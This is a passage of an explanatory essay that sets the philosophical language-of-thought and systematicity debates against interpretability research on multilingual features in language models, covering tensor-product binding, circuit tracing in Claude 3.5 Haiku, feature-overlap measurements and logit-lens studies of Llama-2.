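# The language of thought and systematicity debates in light of multilingual features in language models

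## The two debates and what a multilingual feature is

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a study of the internal workings of its language model, Claude. Its summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), reported that Claude "sometimes thinks in a conceptual space that is shared between languages". Anthropic took this to suggest that the model has "a kind of universal 'language of thought'". The evidence came from simple sentences that asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same internal components for smallness and oppositeness became active in each language, and the model then answered in the language of the question.

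"Language of thought" is also the name of a hypothesis in philosophy and cognitive science, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived in 1975. It holds that people think in an inner code that has words and a grammar but is not a spoken language. Anthropic's finding can be compared to this hypothesis because it also involves a layer of meaning that underlies the words of any particular language.

In a second debate, which complicates the comparison, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks, which include language models, cannot explain why human thought is systematic unless they merely implement a language of thought. If Claude has such a language, a network has acquired by training what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks lacked. *Language and Thought* (2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson. It treats language models as proof that a system can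 learn to reason with natural language without first having a language of thought, a possibility that Fodor dismissed. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly the language of thought hypothesis claims.

### Fodor's hypothesis

Philosophers call the inner code Mentalese. The idea predates Fodor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* credits the medieval philosopher William of Ockham with the first systematic treatment, around 1323. Mentalese has words that denote whales and mammals, which can combine into a sentence meaning that whales are mammals. To believe that whales are mammals is to stand in a certain relation to that inner sentence. Philosophers often describe this as having the sentence in a "belief box", with other boxes for desires, intentions and other attitudes. Reasoning is a chain of such sentences, each causing the next. For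 example, someone who believes *whales are mammals* and *Moby Dick is a whale* goes on to believe *Moby Dick is a mammal*.

The code is not a natural language such as English or French. Porot and Mandelbaum, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, compare it to the machine language of a computer or the formal languages of logic. Rey (1998) writes in *Language of thought* that people who claim not to think in words could have such a code, and so could even chimpanzees, which speak no language.

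Fodor based his case for the hypothesis on the psychology of the time. The best theories of perception, decision-making and language comprehension already described the mind as computing. Fodor argued that "computation presupposes a medium of computation", and he proposed Mentalese as that medium.

The hypothesis also requires that when someone thinks that P and Q, a representation that means P occurs as part of the larger representation. Philosophers call such a part a constituent. In "John ran and Mary jumped", "John ran" is a constituent, but "ran and Mary" is not, since it has no meaning of its own. Fodor's claim is about the mental event that carries the content *P and Q*, and it goes beyond the widely accepted view that the content itself has *P* as a part. This distinction matters for neural networks because a network could have a state that stands for *P and Q* without any part of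 that state standing for *P*. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, reserve the term "classical" for architectures in which complex representations literally contain their parts and the system's operations respond to that structure.

### The representational and the computational version

In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that Fodor's label "language of thought" covers two claims of very different strength. The weaker, representational claim is that thought involves representations with a sentence-like structure. At a minimum, representations of things (*Biden*) and properties (*president*) combine into a representation with a truth value (*Biden is president*). There may also be counterparts of "and", "all" and "always". Chalmers accepts this version and thinks most philosophers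 and cognitive scientists do too, partly because it implies nothing about the underlying mechanism.

The computational version adds that thinking is computation over these same representations. The smallest items that carry meaning are also the smallest items that the mind's rules operate on. In a conventional computer program, for example, the symbol for Biden is a single unit, and the program's rules apply to it as a whole, regardless of its internal make-up.

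Most neural networks do not work that way. They represent Biden as a pattern across many numerical units and do arithmetic on the individual units, which mean little or nothing by themselves. Chalmers calls this subsymbolic computation and holds that it rules out the computational version. It leaves the representational version open, because patterns can combine in regular ways into new patterns, whatever the underlying arithmetic. Chalmers suggests it is "arguable" that large language models have structured representations of facts with subsymbolic processing underneath.

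It is not always clear which version an author means. Chalmers was replying to Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum. Their survey *The best game in town* finds evidence of a language of thought across much of psychology. They identify it by six properties that tend to occur together: discrete constituents, role-filler independence, predicate–argument structure, logical operators, inferential promiscuity (roughly, a readiness to enter into many automatic inferences) and abstract content. Chalmers objects that this list describes structured representation and leaves the more controversial thesis about computation undefended. Fodor himself sometimes includes computation in the definition and sometimes does not. The same experiment on a language model can therefore support the hypothesis on one reading and count against it on the other.

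### Compositionality, productivity and systematicity

A system of representation is compositional if the meanings of the parts and the way they are combined determine the meaning of the whole. *The wave crashed on the beach* and *the wave receded on the beach* have the same structure and differ in one constituent, and their meanings differ accordingly.

Productivity is the capacity to form an unlimited number of thoughts from a limited stock of concepts. Anyone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, and so on, limited only by memory and patience. Critics object that no one ever has infinitely many thoughts, so the capacity is an idealisation that a theory need not explain.

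Systematicity means that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think its recombinations. For example, people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. A traveller could memorise the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Speakers of a language are never in that position, and Fodor and Pylyshyn infer that the two thoughts must consist of the same parts in different arrangements.

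In this literature, a role is a place in a structure, such as the one who loves, and a filler is the item that occupies it, such as John. Binding is the mechanism that records which filler occupies which role. If a system has role-filler independence, John is the same item whether he loves or is loved.

Systematicity is primarily a fact about abilities, and inner structure is inferred from them. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) stresses that Fodor and Pylyshyn define systematicity as a link between capacities, but locate compositionality in the system of representations itself. A model that handles every recombination correctly has shown the ability, but only examining its internal states can establish whether they have matching parts.

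### What is inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token position, the network keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

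A layer is one stage of processing, and the text passes through many of them in sequence. In a transformer, the design that Claude and most other language models use, each layer has two components. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at one word can pick up material from earlier words. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position separately. Both add their results to the running vector, so that at any given position

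new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Before the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the model's next-token prediction.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a text, and they come without labels. Studying single neurons gives limited help in interpreting them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Anthropic's claim, notes that a neuron typically performs many seemingly unrelated functions, perhaps because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that responds to an identifiable property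 of the input or output, such as a particular word, a sentiment or a plan to end a line of verse with "rabbit".

One tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites an activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here each d is a direction in the dictionary, the f beside it measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training pushes the sum to be close to x and nearly all the f's to be zero. The dictionary may have millions of entries, but only a few describe the model's state at any one token. A researcher then reads the passages on which an entry is most active and labels the entry.

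Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of this tool called a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million features. A transcoder learns to imitate what the MLPs do to the activations, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point. They used it to build a replacement model that approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, and to trace which features strengthen or weaken which others. The approximation is imperfect, so they had to add error terms for whatever the features missed. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

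A multilingual feature is a feature that responds to the same content in several languages, such as "small", "petit" and "小". Other features are specific to one language, such as a feature that responds to an opening quotation mark in French text. Models other than Anthropic's also have multilingual features. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), by another group, found shared representations and consistent internal circuits for equivalent queries across languages.

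### Testing a feature by changing it

A feature can respond reliably to a concept and still have no influence on what the model does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To rule it out, researchers alter the activations during a run and see whether the output changes. In one test, they asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. They found a pattern for soccer in the activations. When they replaced it with an equally strong pattern for rugby, Claude answered "rugby".

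Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with activations from another run. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers "Austin", and features for Texas are active as it works out the answer. Lindsey and colleagues ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features that represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This was a selective form of patching, because the researchers transferred a group of features and did not replace the rest of the model's internal state.

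Steering adds or subtracts a direction without needing a matching run. When Claude 3.5 Haiku followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit", a feature for "rabbit" was already active at the line break. When researchers suppressed that feature, the model ended the second line with "habit" instead. They also injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 other poems, and the model ended its next line with the injected word 70% of the time. Of the positions they tried in the "grab it" poem, steering had an effect only at the line break. Steering can therefore help show where a representation affects the output, as well as whether it does.

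### One French sentence

A model is given the unfinished sentence *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is '"), which ends with an opening quotation mark. It has to predict the next token, and the right answer is "grand".

The model receives the text as tokens, and the single word "contraire" takes up several of them. Early layers have to combine these before features for the idea of an opposite become active. At "petit", early features represent the word's connection with size. At the final quotation mark, other early features indicate that the text is French, based on the style of the opening quotation mark and other cues in the surrounding words.

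In the middle layers, the vector at the final position contains features for antonyms. Together with the information about size from "petit", they activate features that promote words for "large". These features are multilingual. Lindsey and colleagues found much the same mechanism in the English and Chinese versions of the sentence, and 20 of the 27 features they classed as multilingual were active in all three languages. Only 10 of the 27 were influential enough to be kept in the simplified diagram for every language, so the three computations are similar but not identical.

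The features that detect French act on a separate path. In the late layers, they combine with the "large" features to favour the French word, and the model outputs "grand".

The antonym features appear to turn "small" into "large" by changing the model's attention patterns. The replacement model copies these patterns from the original model, so the trace doesn't show how the change happens. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method. It matters for the language of thought hypothesis because this is the step at which one concept operates on another.

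### Three questions in one phrase

The French sentence gives good reason to think that the model uses some of the same concepts in French, English and Chinese. It doesn't show whether those concepts combine by a grammar, or whether the model thinks by operating on such combinations. A dictionary that gives one definition for "small", "petit" and "小" has shared entries but no grammar. A system could also have a separate, fully grammatical code for each language, with nothing shared between them. Fodor's hypothesis requires a grammar but not sharing across languages, as Rey's chimpanzees show, since they have no spoken languages for the code to be neutral between.

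In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it might be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. A list of active concepts can also omit the order of a thought, since the features for John, loving and Mary may be active whoever loves whom. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) anticipated the proposal to add features for "John as lover" and "Mary as beloved". If these are unanalysed items, "John as lover" has no more in common with "John as beloved" than with "has a handle", and it is a mystery why a thinker who has the first should also have the second. A grammar requires that John be the same filler in both roles and that something bind him to the right one. "The opposite of small" is a weak test of this, because only one arrangement of its two concepts makes sense. A model with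 *opposite* and *small* both active could arrive at "large" without any record of which applied to which.

Even if a model binds fillers to roles, it may not be making inferences. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) argues that, on an account of inference close to Fodor's, representations with full propositional structure are not enough. The model must also move from one representation to the next because of that structure. In a classical system, a single operation takes *P and Q* to *P* whatever P and Q are about, which is why anyone who can draw the inference about whales can draw it about trains. A network might have both structured representations but get from the first to the second through associations specific to the subject matter, or through arithmetic that ignores the parts. It would then satisfy Chalmers's representational version of the language of thought hypothesis but not the computational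 one.

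## The argument that networks cannot explain systematic thought, and the replies

In the 1980s many psychologists and computer scientists were building models of the mind out of neural networks, an approach called connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that brains are networks and that networks can learn. They denied that the principles of networks describe thinking itself, as opposed to the machinery that carries it out. Their argument of 1988 has six steps:

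1. Thinking involves inner states that represent the world.
2. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
3. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it and not merely allow for it.
4. The explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
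5. A network whose representations lack such parts cannot give this explanation.
6. A network that has such parts, and whose processes respond to their arrangement, is a classical architecture built out of network components.

The conclusion is that connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or succeeds by implementing the language of thought that connectionists hoped to replace.

The evidence for systematicity is mostly that exceptions to it would be very odd. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but can't learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger, however much it is trained. They admit that only observation can settle whether such animals exist, but expect them to be rare if they exist at all. Inference seems to be systematic too. Nobody infers that John went to the store from "John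 and Mary went" and from "John, Mary, Susan and Sally went", but fails to infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went".

A network could have a unit for each of these thoughts and the right connections between them. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that it could just as easily have some of the units and not the others. Nothing in the principles of networks rules out a mind that draws an inference from some premises but not from others of the same form. A connectionist might add a rule that every network with a unit for *aRb* also has one for *bRa*, but would then have to explain why minds in nature follow it. Classical architecture was the only mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of that could ensure this.

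They illustrate the difference with two simple machines that infer *A* from *A and B*. In the network, a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The labels are only for the reader, and changing them would not affect how the network runs. The classical machine writes P on its tape whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there, whereas the network needs a new connection for each new pair.

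Shared parts are also of little use unless they mean the same thing wherever they occur. Knowing the words "kick" and "bucket" doesn't help someone understand the idiom "kick the bucket". Similarly, if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this inference is safe only if "slower than" stands for the same relation each time. This requirement poses a difficulty for networks because their internal patterns for a word often vary with its context.

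The sixth step depends on a distinction between levels of explanation. An ordinary computer is also a mass of electrical elements that excite one another, but we don't describe a payroll program in those terms. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to using networks to explain how brains carry out symbolic computation. Such an explanation would not change the theory of thinking, much as molecular physics doesn't prevent geologists from talking about rocks and rivers.

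Connectionists could also grant that mental representations have structure but hold that the mind gets from one to the next by association. Chalmers leaves open a similar position for language models. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that this combination could work. They wrote that a theorist with structured representations and only association to operate on them is "in the position of having the can but not the opener", because association makes one state more likely to follow another without regard to how either is put together.

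### Why a list of features is not enough

A natural reply is that a network can represent a thought by a set of features, with the features as its parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that this confuses the features that define a concept with the concept's constituents. A network might represent *cup* by several features, one of which is *has a handle*. But *has a handle* is a property of cups, not a part of the concept in the way that the word "Mary" is a part of the sentence "John loves Mary". Spreading a representation over many neurons does not give it constituents either, since the activity of a single neuron may not represent anything.

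Besides leaving systematicity unexplained, features that include a role, such as *John as agent* and *Mary as patient* (the one who acts and the one acted upon), break down when there are two clauses. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would consist of these features:

*John as agent, loves, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hates, Sally as patient.*

The belief that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally would have exactly the same features, because none of them records which agent goes with which verb. One could add a more specific feature, such as *John as agent of loving Mary*, but then the system needs about as many basic features as a language has sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has on the order of as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. The alternative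 is to build the complex features from simpler ones by rule, but that means accepting that representations have a grammar.

A sparse autoencoder's list of active features is open to the same objection.

### A network with roles and fillers

In reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist then at the University of Colorado, developed a way for networks to represent structure. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), he pointed out that most earlier networks had handled structure with separate banks of units. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, took in seven letters at a time, with a separate bank for each position. Such banks work like the storage slots of an ordinary computer. Smolensky wanted both the roles in a structure and the items that fill them to be patterns that could spread over the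 whole network.

The method gives each filler and each role a vector, multiplies every number in the filler by every number in its role, and adds up the results for the whole structure. Take two fillers and two roles:

John = (1, 0), Mary = (0, 1)

agent = (1, 0), patient = (0, 1)

If a network represents a sentence by adding its word vectors together, it can't tell who loves whom. John + Mary = (1, 1), and Mary + John = (1, 1) too. The tensor product, written ⊗, produces a small grid of numbers instead. There is a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role, and a semicolon marks the end of a row. For "John loves Mary" the calculation is:

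John ⊗ agent = [1 0; 0 0]

Mary ⊗ patient = [0 0; 0 1]

sum = [1 0; 0 1]

For "Mary loves John" it is:

Mary ⊗ agent = [0 0; 1 0]

John ⊗ patient = [0 1; 0 0]

sum = [0 1; 1 0]

The two sentences now have different representations, although the vectors for John, Mary, agent and patient are the same in both. (The verb is missing to keep the grids small. It would need a filler and a role of its own, and the grids would grow to three rows and three columns.)

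A network can also recover the fillers. To find the agent, it multiplies each row of the grid by the agent vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products in that row. With "John loves Mary", the first row gives 1×1 + 0×0 = 1 and the second gives 0×1 + 1×0 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for John. The same steps applied to "Mary loves John" give (0, 1), the vector for Mary.

In this example the agent has the first column to itself, so the grid is hardly different from NETtalk's separate banks. The method doesn't require separate columns. If the agent were (0.6, 0.8) and the patient (0.8, −0.6), every number in the grid would depend on both roles. "John loves Mary" would become [0.6 0.8; 0.8 −0.6], and multiplying its rows by the new agent vector would still give (1, 0).

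Whatever fills a role can be recovered exactly as long as no role vector is a combination of the others. If a network represents three roles in only two dimensions, retrieving the agent also retrieves some of whatever fills the other roles. Smolensky's representations therefore get worse gradually as structures become too large for the network.

The trouble with two clauses returns if the network adds two grids together. "John loves Mary" plus "Bill hates Sally" would mix John and Bill in the role of agent, and Mary and Sally in the role of patient. Smolensky's method avoids this by treating each grid as a filler and binding it to a further role, such as *first clause* or *second clause*. It uses the same vector for John at every level, so it also avoids Fodor and Pylyshyn's explosion of basic features. But the representations grow with each level of structure. If fillers have 100 numbers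 and roles have 10, a simple clause takes 1,000 numbers, and a clause within a larger structure takes 10,000.

Smolensky proposed that a network should represent a sentence's structure and then process it as networks usually do, by satisfying many soft constraints at once. Discrete rules would describe the result only approximately. He did not regard this as a way of running symbolic programs on network hardware. He thought such programs were brittle, and that a network that merely implemented them would be faster and more tolerant of faults but "just as brittle".

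### Whether the parts are really there

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) argued that Smolensky had not escaped the dilemma. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes "John", but a network that goes into the state [1 0; 0 1] doesn't also go into the state [1 0; 0 0]. The grid for *John as agent* exists in the theorist's calculation, while the network contains only the sum. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that such parts are not really present, so they cannot cause anything and therefore cannot explain the mind's abilities.

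This objection has some force, because a sum does not determine which parts were added to produce it. Suppose that the vectors for John and the agent role were both (0.6, 0.8), and that those for Mary and the patient role were both (0.8, −0.6). The two products would then be [0.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64] and [0.64 −0.48; −0.48 0.36], which also add up to [1 0; 0 1].

But the rest of the network may depend on one particular way of dividing the grid into parts. If later connections multiply the grid by (1, 0) to extract who is acting, their output depends on what the network bound to that vector. If Mary replaces John in that role, the later stages receive Mary's vector instead of John's. On this view, a part is real if the system can respond to it separately, as a tuning fork responds to its own note in a chord even though the chord reaches it as one fluctuating pressure.

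A network can even respond to a representation's structure without taking the representation apart. Multiplying any grid on the right by [0 1; 1 0] swaps its columns, which turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". The same fixed connections do this for all fillers, including ones that weren't used to set them. Around 1990, connectionists trained networks to perform transformations of this kind directly on distributed representations. Robert Hadley, of Simon Fraser University, also argued against Fodor and McLaughlin that constituents can have causal effects in networks as well as in classical systems.

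These answers meet the objection about causes, but they make the other half of the dilemma more pressing. The more reliably a network responds to roles and fillers, the more it looks like a classical architecture with an unusual way of storing its symbols. If the language of thought hypothesis allows the parts of a symbol to be physically laid out in any way, Smolensky's networks have a language of thought. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* partly supports this view. It criticizes Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument but holds that the supposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's, do not refute their conclusion. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, add that connectionists had been working on structured representations for years, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

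The exchange did not end in agreement. Smolensky answered Fodor and McLaughlin in sixty-seven pages, and McLaughlin (1997) offered only a partial reply in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*. In *On being systematically connectionist*, Niklasson and van Gelder (1994) noted that researchers had proposed quite a number of networks as meeting the challenge, but thought it generally unclear whether any of them did.

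### Structure does not guarantee systematicity

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that Smolensky had described networks that could be systematic, whereas the challenge was to explain why minds have to be. A designer can give a network the vectors for John as agent and Mary as patient but leave out the means of binding Mary to the agent role and John to the patient role.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003), applied this standard to classical theories and argued that compositional representations do not make a system systematic either. Suppose a grammar's only sentences are "John loves Mary" and "John loves Sue". The parts of each sentence and their arrangement determine its meaning, but the grammar has no sentence meaning that Mary loves John. To exclude such grammars, a classicist has to add that the same names can appear before and after the verb, and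 this looks much like the connectionist's rule that a unit for *aRb* comes with a unit for *bRa*. Hadley likewise concluded that, in one sense of the word, neither architecture guarantees systematicity.

Aizawa's point weakens the inference from systematic behaviour to a classical architecture, but it does not affect the simpler claim that shared parts make systematicity easier to achieve. A grammar with one category of names is simpler than one with two, so a learner that favours simple solutions might arrive at it. Training could then supply some of the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, though experiments are needed to establish whether it does so in a given network.

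Anyone running such an experiment has to specify how much systematicity they are testing for. In his 1994 paper *Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, Hadley proposed grades based on how far the test sentences differ from the training sentences. A network is weakly systematic if it can handle new sentences after training in which every word appeared in every position it is allowed to take. It is quasi-systematic if it can also handle sentences inside other sentences, provided that each word in the inner sentence appeared in the same position in some simple training sentence. Strong systematicity requires handling words in positions where they never appeared in training. For example, a strongly systematic network trained on sentences with "Mary" only after verbs would correctly process "Mary loves John".

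Hadley thought that children reach the strong grade and that the networks of the time had not been shown to do so. He examined two networks that learned language from examples, one by Jeffrey Elman and one by Mark St. John and James McClelland, as apparent counterexamples to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The grades are hard to apply to a large language model because its training text contains most common words in most of the positions they can take. Good performance on ordinary sentences may therefore be evidence of only the weak grade, and tests on new combinations have to use invented words or unusual arrangements.

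### Doubts about the premise

Both sides usually assumed that language and thought are systematic. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, argued that nobody had said clearly what this means. The obvious definition is that if two expressions belong to the same grammatical category, either can replace the other and leave a grammatical sentence. Johnson argued that this is false, since English has many exceptions. We can say "John stowed his gear" but not "John put his gear", because "put" needs a place. We can also say "show Martha the book" but not "describe Martha the book", and "the men can each read the book" but not "the men can every read the book".

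A defender of systematicity might divide the categories more finely, so that "put" and "stow" no longer belong together. Johnson replies with the verbs "boil", "eat" and "cook". We can say "Mary boiled the meat" and "the meat boiled", but "Mary boiled" doesn't mean that she boiled something. We can say "Mary ate the meat" and "Mary ate", but "the meat ate" doesn't mean that the meat was eaten. "Cook" allows both patterns. Linguists explain this by placing "cook" in two overlapping categories, one with "boil" and one with "eat". Three separate categories would fit the same facts but wouldn't explain why "cook" behaves partly like each of the other verbs. If one keeps inventing categories until every exception disappears, the claim that language is systematic becomes true by definition and needs no explanation.

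The same difficulty arises in testing whether a network is systematic. Johnson imagines a network that accepts "John loves Sue" and "Shot loves John" but rejects "Sue loves John". It has clearly not learned English, but its language is perfectly systematic under some way of sorting the words into categories. A critic who calls the network unsystematic must therefore first say which categories count.

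Johnson finds even less evidence that thought is systematic. People mostly infer this from the supposed systematicity of language, or find it obvious by introspection, which is a poor guide to the workings of the mind. Johnson can imagine a small black box inside a large glass sphere but doubts he can imagine a large glass sphere inside a small black box. This example is not decisive, because the ability at issue is understanding, and one has to understand the second arrangement to see that it is impossible.

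Most of the grammatical examples have the same limitation. "Alice described Martha the book" is bad English, but any English speaker can tell what it means. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that it is uncertain how systematic natural languages are, and their argument needs only a widespread pattern in what people can think. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) defended the premise by spelling out what systematicity is, hoping to make it clear that thought has it. Johnson's criticism does show that an experimenter should decide in advance which items are interchangeable, and give a reason that doesn't depend on the results. People's names, as in "John loves Mary", are a fairly safe choice, but verbs and quantifiers are not.

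### A checklist for the inside of a network

The six properties in *The best game in town* are a useful guide to what to look for in a network's internal states. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum proposed them for human and animal minds, and the tests below adapt them to networks.

| Property | What would count as evidence in a network | Could shared features bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Researchers can replace the part for John with the part for Bill and leave the rest of the thought as it was | Partly |
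| Role-filler independence | John has the same representation as agent and as patient, apart from the role, and one method of reading out the agent works for fillers it was not fitted to | No |
| Predicate–argument structure | The state records that loving has two places and what fills each, even when another clause is present | No |
| Logical operators | A component for "not", "and" or "all" has the same effect on any content it applies to | Only by suggesting candidates |
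| Inferential promiscuity | Information from one subject enters readily into inferences about others | Not without further tests |
| Abstract content | The same state represents a thing or property across different wordings, languages or kinds of input | Yes |

Features shared across languages are good evidence that a model represents abstract content, such as smallness, but weaker evidence that its representations have discrete constituents. If researchers can remove such a feature or swap it for another, and only the corresponding part of the output changes, then the feature behaves like a separable part. If they observe only that it becomes active, it may be a property of the thought rather than a constituent, as *has a handle* is a property associated with *cup*.

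A feature for "opposite" or "not" that is active in several languages might be an operator. To show that it is, researchers would have to find out what it acts on and whether it has the same effect on different contents. To show inferential promiscuity, they would also need evidence about use, such as a fact inserted in one context that then affects conclusions in many others. Fodor and Pylyshyn would also require that one process draw all inferences of the same logical form.

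Sharing features across languages has almost no bearing on whether a model has role-filler independence or predicate–argument structure. Suppose that a model translates "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" into three languages and represents each sentence by adding up its words. It would represent both sentences as (1, 1) in all three languages, so the representation would not record who loves whom.

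Because the six properties tend to occur together, evidence for one should raise the probability of the others somewhat. But that pattern comes from research on people and animals, and a trained network might not follow it. The pattern is also disputed for people. In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, Lupyan (2023) argues that discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators all fit human cognition poorly. If Lupyan is right, a network could lack these three properties and still resemble a human mind. *The best game in town* itself allows that minds may contain several formats, including some like those of deep neural networks, so it is best to test each property separately and on particular tasks.

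## Measurements of how much models share between languages

A model could share concepts between languages for one phrase, such as "the opposite of small", without doing so in general. Researchers have therefore compared models' activations on thousands of translated texts. Most of these studies observe a model without altering it, so they can find representations that languages share but can't establish what the model does with them.

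### The overlap score

In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers, Lindsey and colleagues followed their antonym example with a broader measurement. They collected paragraphs on many topics, which Claude translated into French and Chinese. For each version of a paragraph, they recorded the features that became active anywhere in the text. They then compared the versions two at a time, separately for each layer:

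overlap = number of features active in both texts ÷ number of features active in either text

The score, called the Jaccard index, is 1 if the two texts activate exactly the same features and 0 if they share none.

In an invented example, an English paragraph activates 200 features at one layer and its French translation activates 180, with 120 active in both. That makes 200 + 180 − 120 = 260 different features, so the overlap is 120/260, or about 0.46. An unrelated French paragraph also activates 180 features but shares only 50 with the English one, so the overlap is 50/330, or about 0.15. Any two paragraphs have some things in common, such as commas and full stops, so the evidence for shared meaning is the gap between the two scores.

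Lindsey and colleagues used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. They found that features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while middle-layer features were more often shared. This fits the idea that early layers assemble tokens into words and late layers turn meanings back into tokens. Anthropic reported that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese. Those pairs matter most because English and French share an alphabet and many similar spellings, which could account for some of their overlap.

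The score counts a feature that is active on one word as heavily as one that is active throughout, so it could depend on the length of the text. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that longer samples show higher overlap between translations. They considered two explanations. Longer texts might collect more activations unrelated to meaning, such as stray weak ones or features that track position in the text. Alternatively, the model might build up a fuller representation as it processes more text, one that is similar in both languages.

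To decide between these explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences. The first and last sentences were about equally long on average, so an effect of length alone should have given similar scores. Instead, the last sentences usually overlapped more. In unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more than the last. Jermyn and Gurnee presented this as a preliminary result, but it is good evidence against length alone as the explanation. The result doesn't show how much of the added overlap comes from the last sentence itself, since by then the model also has the topic of the whole paragraph to represent.

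### The logit lens and "thinking in English"

Representations that several languages share could still be closer to one of them than to the others. In 2023 an Estonian news report described a language model as thinking in English and translating into Estonian at the last moment. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) quoted this report in *Do Llamas Work in English?* and tested the idea on Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. The models' training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese.

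Their main tool was the logit lens. It applies U, the fixed matrix that turns a model's final vector into token scores (logits), to the vectors in earlier layers, which have the same length. For each layer, this gives the token that would score highest if the model stopped there.

In one prompt, Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" ("flower"), which should be translated as "花". The lens showed "花" in the last layer but "flower" in several middle layers, although the prompt contained no English. The pattern was the same on average over 353 translation prompts. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens showed nothing meaningful up to about layer 40. The English word was then more probable than the Chinese word until about layer 70, after which the Chinese word was more probable. A fill-in-the-blank task gave a similar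 pattern. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese token rose at the same time as that of the English token, or earlier.

Wendler and colleagues concluded that the model works with concepts, and that these concepts are biased towards English. They did not conclude that it translates into English and then out again, because the lens detects only the part of a vector that affects the scores. Suppose a vector is (3, 1, 10), and U takes the first number as the score for "flower" and the second as the score for "花", and ignores the third. The lens would rank "flower" first, but most of the vector is in the third number, which could hold the concept of a flower, the instruction to answer in Chinese or anything else that later layers need. Llama-2's vectors during the English phase were mostly of this kind, with large components that had little effect on the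 next token.

Lindsey and colleagues found that multilingual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku had stronger direct connections to English output words than to words in other languages. Output in French or Chinese depended more on intermediate features that express a particular concept in a particular language. The researchers described English as the model's default output.

### Sharing without a dominant language

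In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined separately whether translations have similar representations and whether those representations are near the words of one language. The logit lens tends to conflate these two questions. They compared two versions of Llama with Baichuan-2, whose training text was mostly Chinese, and BLOOM, whose training text had no dominant language.

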